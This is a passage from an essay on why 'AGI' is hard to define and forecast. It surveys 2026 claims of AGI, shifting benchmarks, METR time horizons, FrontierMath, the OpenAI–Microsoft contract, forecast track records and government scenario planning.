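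The argument that followed was partly about facts, although *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats it as almost entirely about definitions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes Chollet's objection, first made in 2019, that benchmarks measure skill and that developers can produce skill with enough training data. This objection raises the factual question of whether the problems were new to GPT-4. The model could guess missing answer options from a well-known exam, which suggests that some exam questions were not. The objection also raises the definitional question of whether a skill acquired from vast amounts of data counts as intelligence.

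Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made a bolder claim than Bubeck and colleagues. It predicted that people would one day regard the language models of the time as the first AGIs, just as they now regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was slow and unreliable but could be programmed for many different kinds of calculation. By the essay's standard, AGI only has to be general and can be quite bad at many things. Chen and colleagues required depth as well as breadth.

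### What AI companies and their critics said in late 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler reports that Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the press briefing, but also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Brockman had been more direct in an interview recorded before the release, Thompson's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). According to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, he also said in the interview that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross the threshold most people have in mind. The two remarks are consistent if his own threshold is lower than most people's.

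Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, then declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. If he was right the first time, Astra didn't bring about AGI. Nvidia also sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. The AGI Society, which runs an annual research conference on AGI, pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

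Other people at OpenAI gave different answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said before the release that AGI was very close and that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, was already near the threshold (龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). He had also called AGI an extremely vague term (吴, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*). 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that OpenAI executives put the company 80 per cent of the way to AGI and expected to have an AGI system for internal use by the end of 2026. These people presumably had access to the same models and test results, so their answers are some of the best evidence that part of the disagreement is over what "AGI" means, though executives may also choose their words to suit investors.

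Some forecasts only appear to contradict the claim that AGI has arrived. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published four days after the release, summarises the views of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expected AI smarter than humans within our lifetime. He could accept that AGI had arrived and still expect this, because he meant something more capable than AGI.

Outside OpenAI, Hassabis still put AGI two to three years away in October. The same month, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argued that AGI was impossible, because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. That claim is about what machines can ever do, so a better definition of AGI would not resolve it.

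虎嗅网 argues that AGI can't have arrived, because people would have stopped arguing about it if it had. But Feser would go on arguing however capable the machines became, so the dispute could easily continue after AGI had arrived by most other definitions.

The disagreement supports the claim that "AGI" has no agreed meaning, and it shows that a forecast of AGI by the end of 2026 would be very hard to score. It doesn't show that every AGI forecast is hard to score. Minsky reportedly predicted in 1970 that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Smith (2022), in *Chatbots*, remarked that we were "still waiting" 52 years later. He didn't need a definition of general intelligence to say this, because no machine of 1978 came close to meeting any reasonable definition. Serious claims that AGI has arrived became common only after models could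 converse, write programs and pass professional exams. We would expect this if "AGI" is vague but has some meaning, because people start to argue about whether a vague word applies when a borderline case appears.

### McDermott's mileposts since 2007

Since McDermott predicted in 2007 that the mileposts would keep changing, machines have mastered several abilities that people once took as signs of progress towards human-level intelligence.

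Conversation is the clearest example. In January 2022, Smith, an American economist, called chatbots "still dumb after all these years". He argued that computers are very good at finding statistical patterns but can't know what the patterns mean, because they have no experience of the real world. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and by 2025 a model could be judged human more often than real people were. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors now say that passing a Turing test shows little, since chatbots have passed by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. Hayes and Ford criticised the test on similar grounds in 1995, long before any machine did so well at it.

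Smith kept his objection and changed the test. The new test, described in a comment on Leiter Reports, is to ask models to draw a possum and label five body parts. The models draw the animal well but put the labels almost anywhere, so that "ear" may point to a foot. Another commenter thought this was only an engineering problem, caused by training the parts of the model that handle pictures separately from the rest, and expected models to pass within one to three years. If they do, Smith can still say they don't understand what an ear is, but he will need another test to show it.

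Games have followed the same course. Chess had lost much of its value as a sign of intelligence by the time McDermott wrote, but Go was still too hard for computers. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. 吴 recalls that after Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo, people briefly thought that general intelligence must be near. 吴 now considers such victories a poor guide, because games have clear rules, immediate feedback and an automatic referee, which most of life lacks.

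Researchers designed the ARC-AGI-3 games to avoid part of this problem by giving the player no instructions, so a system has to work out both the rules and the aim for itself. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive and a genuine advance but denied that it was proof of AGI. He expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

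Exams lost their value as tests of AGI more predictably. In 2009, AGI researchers treated passing a nine-year-old's school exams as a milestone on the way to human-level AI. Models now pass exams written for doctors and lawyers, but critics object that developers train them on the tests or on very similar questions. Chollet made a general version of this objection in 2019, before models could pass such exams, so he didn't invent it in response to their results.

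Research mathematics has changed fastest. Researchers in Grace's 2023 survey thought machines that could solve a Millennium Prize Problem were probably decades away. By early 2026, models had solved some of the open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors replied that the models had mostly searched through and recombined known techniques, and that some of the questions had remained open because few people had worked on them. Then, in September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The problem is well known, but the AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny. It also pointed out that the system that produced the proof was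 not the one people were calling AGI.

McDermott was therefore right that the mileposts would move, but only partly right that nobody could predict how. Critics had explained in advance why conversation and exams would not be enough. The speed of progress in mathematics was much harder to foresee.

### The AI effect, and a defence of changing the tests

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck described it in her history of the field, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with the short version that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. For example, researchers once considered text recognition a central problem of AI, but most people now think of it as an ordinary feature of a scanner.

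One explanation is that a method looks less intelligent once people understand it. Another is that people want to keep a special place for humans, but this doesn't cover every case. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) mentions that people often say their dog is more intelligent than ChatGPT. They are apparently willing to share some human privileges with animals, but not with machines.

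The AI effect seems to be only partial, since Chen and colleagues concluded in 2026 that machines had passed enough of the tests people had traditionally proposed for AGI. If the effect were complete, no one would ever think AGI had arrived, because each ability would stop counting as soon as a machine had it. Every forecast of AGI would then look wrong to the people who judged it later.

The psychologist Steven Pinker views changing tests more favourably. Defending Marcus and another critic of language models, he argues that it makes no sense in science to choose one benchmark for a question "once and for all", and that researchers should develop more sensitive tests as they learn more. A school that finds its pupils have memorised last year's exam will write a new one without changing what it wants them to learn. Pinker doesn't think this will lead to a good test for AGI, though, because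 he considers the concept of general intelligence meaningless.

Each interpretation can be true of some critics, and their past statements help show which one applies. A critic who explained a test's flaw before any machine passed it has a better claim to be improving the test than one who found the flaw a week after a machine passed. That claim is also stronger if the critic commits to a new standard. At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten difficult tasks that AI might perform by the end of 2027. According to the AGI Society, the two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. If an AI completes eight, Marcus will have to accept the evidence or explain why he has changed his mind.

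### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI because their contract depended on it. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI used the economic definition in its charter, and its board would decide when OpenAI had built a system that met it.

This arrangement provided a way to decide whether AGI had arrived without making the definition clearer. It also gave the decision to OpenAI, which would gain by declaring AGI early because Microsoft would then lose its rights to the new technology. Microsoft would gain from a delay. The $100 billion profit threshold at least gave both companies a number they could check.

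In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement so that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This removed the obvious conflict of interest, but the panel's members would still have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant. Experts disagreed over Chen's commentary a few months later, which suggests that the choice of members might have decided the result.

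In 2026 the companies stopped using AGI as a contractual trigger and replaced it with a fixed term, according to 虎嗅网. When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the word no longer had any contractual effect. A year earlier, the same welcome to "the AGI era" could have started a dispute over a great deal of money, but now he could use the term loosely without that risk.

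Companies often sign contracts with vague words, such as "reasonable" or "material". When they disagree, a court can look at how earlier judges applied the word in similar cases. In a dispute between the two companies over AGI, there would have been no earlier cases of AGI to look at. They could replace the word with a date because they didn't need to know when AGI would arrive to settle how long Microsoft's rights should last.

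## Forecasting measured abilities and consequences instead

Forecasters need an event to forecast, so they can't replace "AGI" with a date, as OpenAI and Microsoft did. But they can choose an event that people can recognise without using the term or agreeing on what intelligence is. Some forecast a measured ability, such as the best score on a set of mathematics problems, and others forecast a consequence, such as the automation of scientific research.

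### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

To measure it, they first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, most of them in software. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and recorded which ones each model completed. Models usually succeed at tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer, so the researchers could fit a curve to each model's results. One way to write such a curve is:

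p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model's chance is one half.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and b is 0.6. It completes 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. It reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 71 minutes or less. A forecast of "a 12-hour horizon" therefore has to state the success rate it refers to. The 12 hours are how long the task takes a person, and the model may finish it much faster.

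The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year.

### How exact the time horizon is

A forecast about time horizons has a much clearer outcome than one about AGI, but it still depends on the choice of tasks. The introduction to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the researchers, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Later that month, the estimate for the same model was 5 hours and 20 minutes. It rose because METR had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, not because the model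 had improved.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the new tasks also changed the trend. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. This made progress look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new collection was better but acknowledged that it measured a slightly different quantity. Anyone who forecasts a horizon should therefore name the version of the task list.

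The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every model's horizon would double and the rate of growth would stay the same. Forecasts of the rate are therefore more reliable than forecasts of a particular horizon length, unless METR recruited faster people for the harder tasks.

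Progress may be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

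The measurements for the best models are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecast that some model would reach 20 hours by the date Opus 4.6 was released might be impossible to score. But METR could narrow the interval by adding long tasks and timing more people, whereas more data would not clarify a phrase such as "almost every job".

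### Freelance projects and research mathematics

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to Nilsson's employment test. It measures how often AI agents, given real freelance projects that clients had paid for, produce work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

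People have to judge whether a logo or a video is as good as a professional's, so the score depends partly on their taste. The score also doesn't translate directly into jobs. A client who gives every project to Fable will get unsatisfactory work more than half the time, and has to check each result to find the good ones. Freelance projects also suit an agent unusually well because the client describes the work in advance and it has a clear end, whereas an employee may have to notice that something needs doing.

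Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, proposed measuring AI by the share of jobs on freelance websites that it could do, but noted that this score could fall even if AI became no less capable. If a site advertises 1,000 jobs and AI can do 400 of them, clients will soon stop advertising those 400. AI can do none of the remaining 600, so its score falls from 40 per cent to zero. Researchers can avoid this by testing every model on the same projects, but those projects will gradually stop reflecting the work freelancers do.

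Scoring mathematics problems depends less on judges' opinions. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of hard problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest set, in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the set saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

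A forecast of when AI would reach 90 per cent on Tier 4 would have been easy to score. But it would have covered only solving problems that someone else had chosen and whose answers someone already knew, whereas mathematicians spend much of their time deciding what to prove.

### Forecasting what AI will do to the world

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, tried to avoid the "baggage" of AGI by focusing on AI's possible effects. In 2021 he defined transformative AI as "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He gave the Industrial Revolution, the beginning of agriculture and the emergence of humans as earlier examples of such a change.

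He then described AI that could bring this about, which he called a process for automating scientific and technological advancement, or PASTA. It would automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. One system could do this, or many together, and none would have to be good at anything else. Karnofsky thought AI narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

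PASTA avoids one difficulty with requiring a machine to match people at every ability, because a collection of programs that could do all of science but could not feed a baby would still qualify. The programs also don't have to think as people do, so Feser and Chollet could agree that PASTA had arrived while denying that it was intelligent.

But a forecast should give a number instead of "essentially all", because small differences in the share of research that AI does can greatly change how fast research goes. Suppose AI does its share instantly and the rest takes as long as it always did. Research then goes ten times as fast if AI does 90 per cent of the work, and a hundred times as fast if it does 99 per cent. This simple model assumes a fixed division of work, but researchers could rearrange projects to rely less on the slow steps, and people would have new work to do, such as checking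 the results. Still, two forecasters who both expect AI to automate "essentially all" of science by 2035 could expect very different rates of discovery.

"Transformative" is even less exact. Historians still disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began, and people living through it could not have said which year it started. A forecaster could make the term precise by asking, for example, when world output will first grow by 30 per cent in a year, a rate that would double the economy in less than three years. That question would have a clear answer, but it would exclude an AI that transformed the world by helping someone start a devastating pandemic, because output would then fall.

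Automating AI research is a narrower consequence that researchers are already trying to measure. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase.

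The automation of AI research could be measured by the share of the work that AI does, by how much faster researchers finish their projects, or by how much faster the resulting models improve. METR's twofold figure refers to the last of these. AI could do most of the work at a company without doubling the rate of improvement, if the remaining work or a shortage of chips limited progress. The rate could also double because the company bought more chips.

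The figure also depends on the scale used, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y-axis of a progress chart) argues that benchmark scores can usually rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. A rise from 40 to 50 might be a small improvement or a huge one. If that is right, it is unclear what "twice as fast" means. The speed-up may also be uneven. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the measures that accelerated were mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

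Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence for METR's estimate. Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a precise forecast of a twofold speed-up would therefore be hard for anyone outside the company to score.

### How exact forecasts have turned out

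In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that AI had improved faster than most people expected (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table gives some of the questions.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
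| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4 per cent (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
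| When AI will solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

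Todd was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath and still expected AI to take until 2030 to reach 97 per cent. He had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, and Marcus had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

Vague definitions can't explain these mistakes, because everyone who forecast the FrontierMath score was predicting the same number and could look it up afterwards. Todd blames two errors in his own reasoning. He didn't know whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise on a test that is still very hard for AI. An improvement that doubles one model's score from 2 per cent to 4 may take another model from 10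 per cent to 20, not just to 12.

The misses are less damning than they look, because the questions are related. Someone who underestimated the general pace of progress in 2025 would probably have guessed too low on mathematics, programming and revenue alike, so six misses may come from one mistake. Eighteen months is also a short period, and progress accelerated during it. Cautious forecasters might do better when progress slows.

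Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd and most others correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output, even though forecasters had misjudged by years when it would acquire certain abilities. If they had predicted those abilities correctly and assumed that jobs would soon disappear, their economic forecasts would have been worse.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, had a similar experience with time horizons. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of it being between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she already considered this forecast much too low, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

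Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 27 hours in November looks close to Cotra's prediction. But she made that prediction when METR was using easier tasks, and the new figure comes from harder ones. Whether she was right may depend on which tasks count, which she had no reason to specify in January. A question that was exact when asked can become ambiguous when the testers improve the test.

### When AI passes the test but the question stays open

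Forecasters usually choose an exact test because it stands for something harder to measure. Second Thoughts observes that AI tends to pass these tests earlier than people expect. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam even though it lacked the memory and reliability that a practising lawyer needs. The exam booklet gave it all the relevant facts, which a lawyer would have to gather in practice.

The same thing happens with much stronger models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. Epoch AI is only one employer, but its staff do much of their work on computers, which ought to suit a language model.

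METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement as well as tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One reason is that developers can train a model on thousands of programming problems and automatically reward correct answers, but they can't do this for choosing research directions when nobody will know for years whether the choice was good.

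A time horizon measured on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to other work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from general benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This shows that a single "length of task" can't describe what a model will do both on tests and inside a company. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, since the estimates are extrapolations and work inside a company is much less tidy than a test.

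Readers often treat the narrow result as an answer to the broad question. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart shows how models perform on a list of tasks, most of them in software. Using it to predict replacement brings back the problem of vague definitions, because people have to decide which tasks an AI must be able to do to replace a knowledge worker.

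Researchers can respond to saturation by writing harder tests, but these cost more as AI improves. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* applies METR's method to 50 tasks that each take 32 hours, with two specialists attempting each task. It estimates that paying for those 3,200 hours of work would cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of creating the tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a team that starts timing people in the spring, when models are at 32 hours, will see them reach 64 before the end of summer.

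Real work makes a better test in some respects, because success at it matters in itself. But employers change jobs as AI improves, so an accountant whom AI replaces in 2035 may do different work from an accountant today. Second Thoughts reviews about ten possible milestones and concludes that only two meet all its requirements. One is excelling at the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for students. The other is a robot that can do the laundry in a house it has never seen. The laundry milestone somewhat resembles Sloman's ladder scenarios.

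### Using forecasts to prepare

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments worry less about the exact date of AGI and treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners similarly choose situations that are plausible, serious and hard to deal with, such as a war over Taiwan, and plan for them without first agreeing on how likely they are.

A government should then decide in advance which observations would make it change those plans. Sarma and colleagues call these triggers and give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects without human help, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

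Forecasting measured abilities and consequences also matches the evidence to the decision. Security measures should respond to what AI can do, and policies on retraining workers can respond to what is happening in the labour market. Funding for research should continue whatever people believe about timelines. In the past two years, a policy trigger based on AI's mathematical ability would have gone off, while one based on unemployment would not have. A trigger based on abilities leaves more time to act than one based on unemployment, but it relies on weaker evidence and may be a false alarm.

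These triggers need definitions too. If "several weeks" in the trigger about software projects means two 40-hour weeks, and METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it will reach the required 80 hours in about May 2027. But AI would still fail at half of tasks that long. If a government requires 80 per cent success, and success falls with task length as steeply as in the example with the 12-hour horizon, the trigger will not be met until about May 2028. The trigger about AI research is even harder to define, because officials would have to choose between counting tasks, counting hours of work and measuring the effect on progress.

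A government can settle such details when it writes the trigger, without persuading the rest of the world to accept them. It can also choose a low threshold if acting too late would be much worse than acting too early. A government that waits for "AGI" can do neither, because it leaves the decision to whoever argues most persuasively about what counts as AGI.

However, scenarios do not make vague forecasts harmless. Suppose a ministry reads that experts expect AGI by 2030 and spends its budget on retraining office workers. If the experts meant a system that does well on tests of reasoning, it could be built by 2030 without putting many people out of work, and the ministry may have neglected the risk that someone would use it to design a virus. An official who reads only the surveyed researchers' date for full automation of labour may also conclude that there is nothing to prepare for this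 century, although the same survey's forecast for machines that can do every task was decades earlier.

Sarma and colleagues recognise that dates differ enormously between definitions, but point out that forecasts under several definitions have all moved earlier. Officials can learn from this that preparation has become more urgent, even if they don't know which definition is best, but they can't learn what to prepare for. They can learn that from a written scenario if it describes what the machines do, who uses them and what they cost, rather than simply beginning with "AGI arrives in 2030".

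Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because officials can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. The ministry could ask how likely AI is to do half of all office work by 2030 if companies can buy as many chips as they like, and if governments restrict the supply. The restriction may be worth considering if the answers are 40 per cent and 15 per cent, but probably isn't, at least for this purpose, if they are 40 and 38. The ministry would first need to define "half of all office work", but even with a perfect definition, forecasters would still have to work out how much the chips matter.
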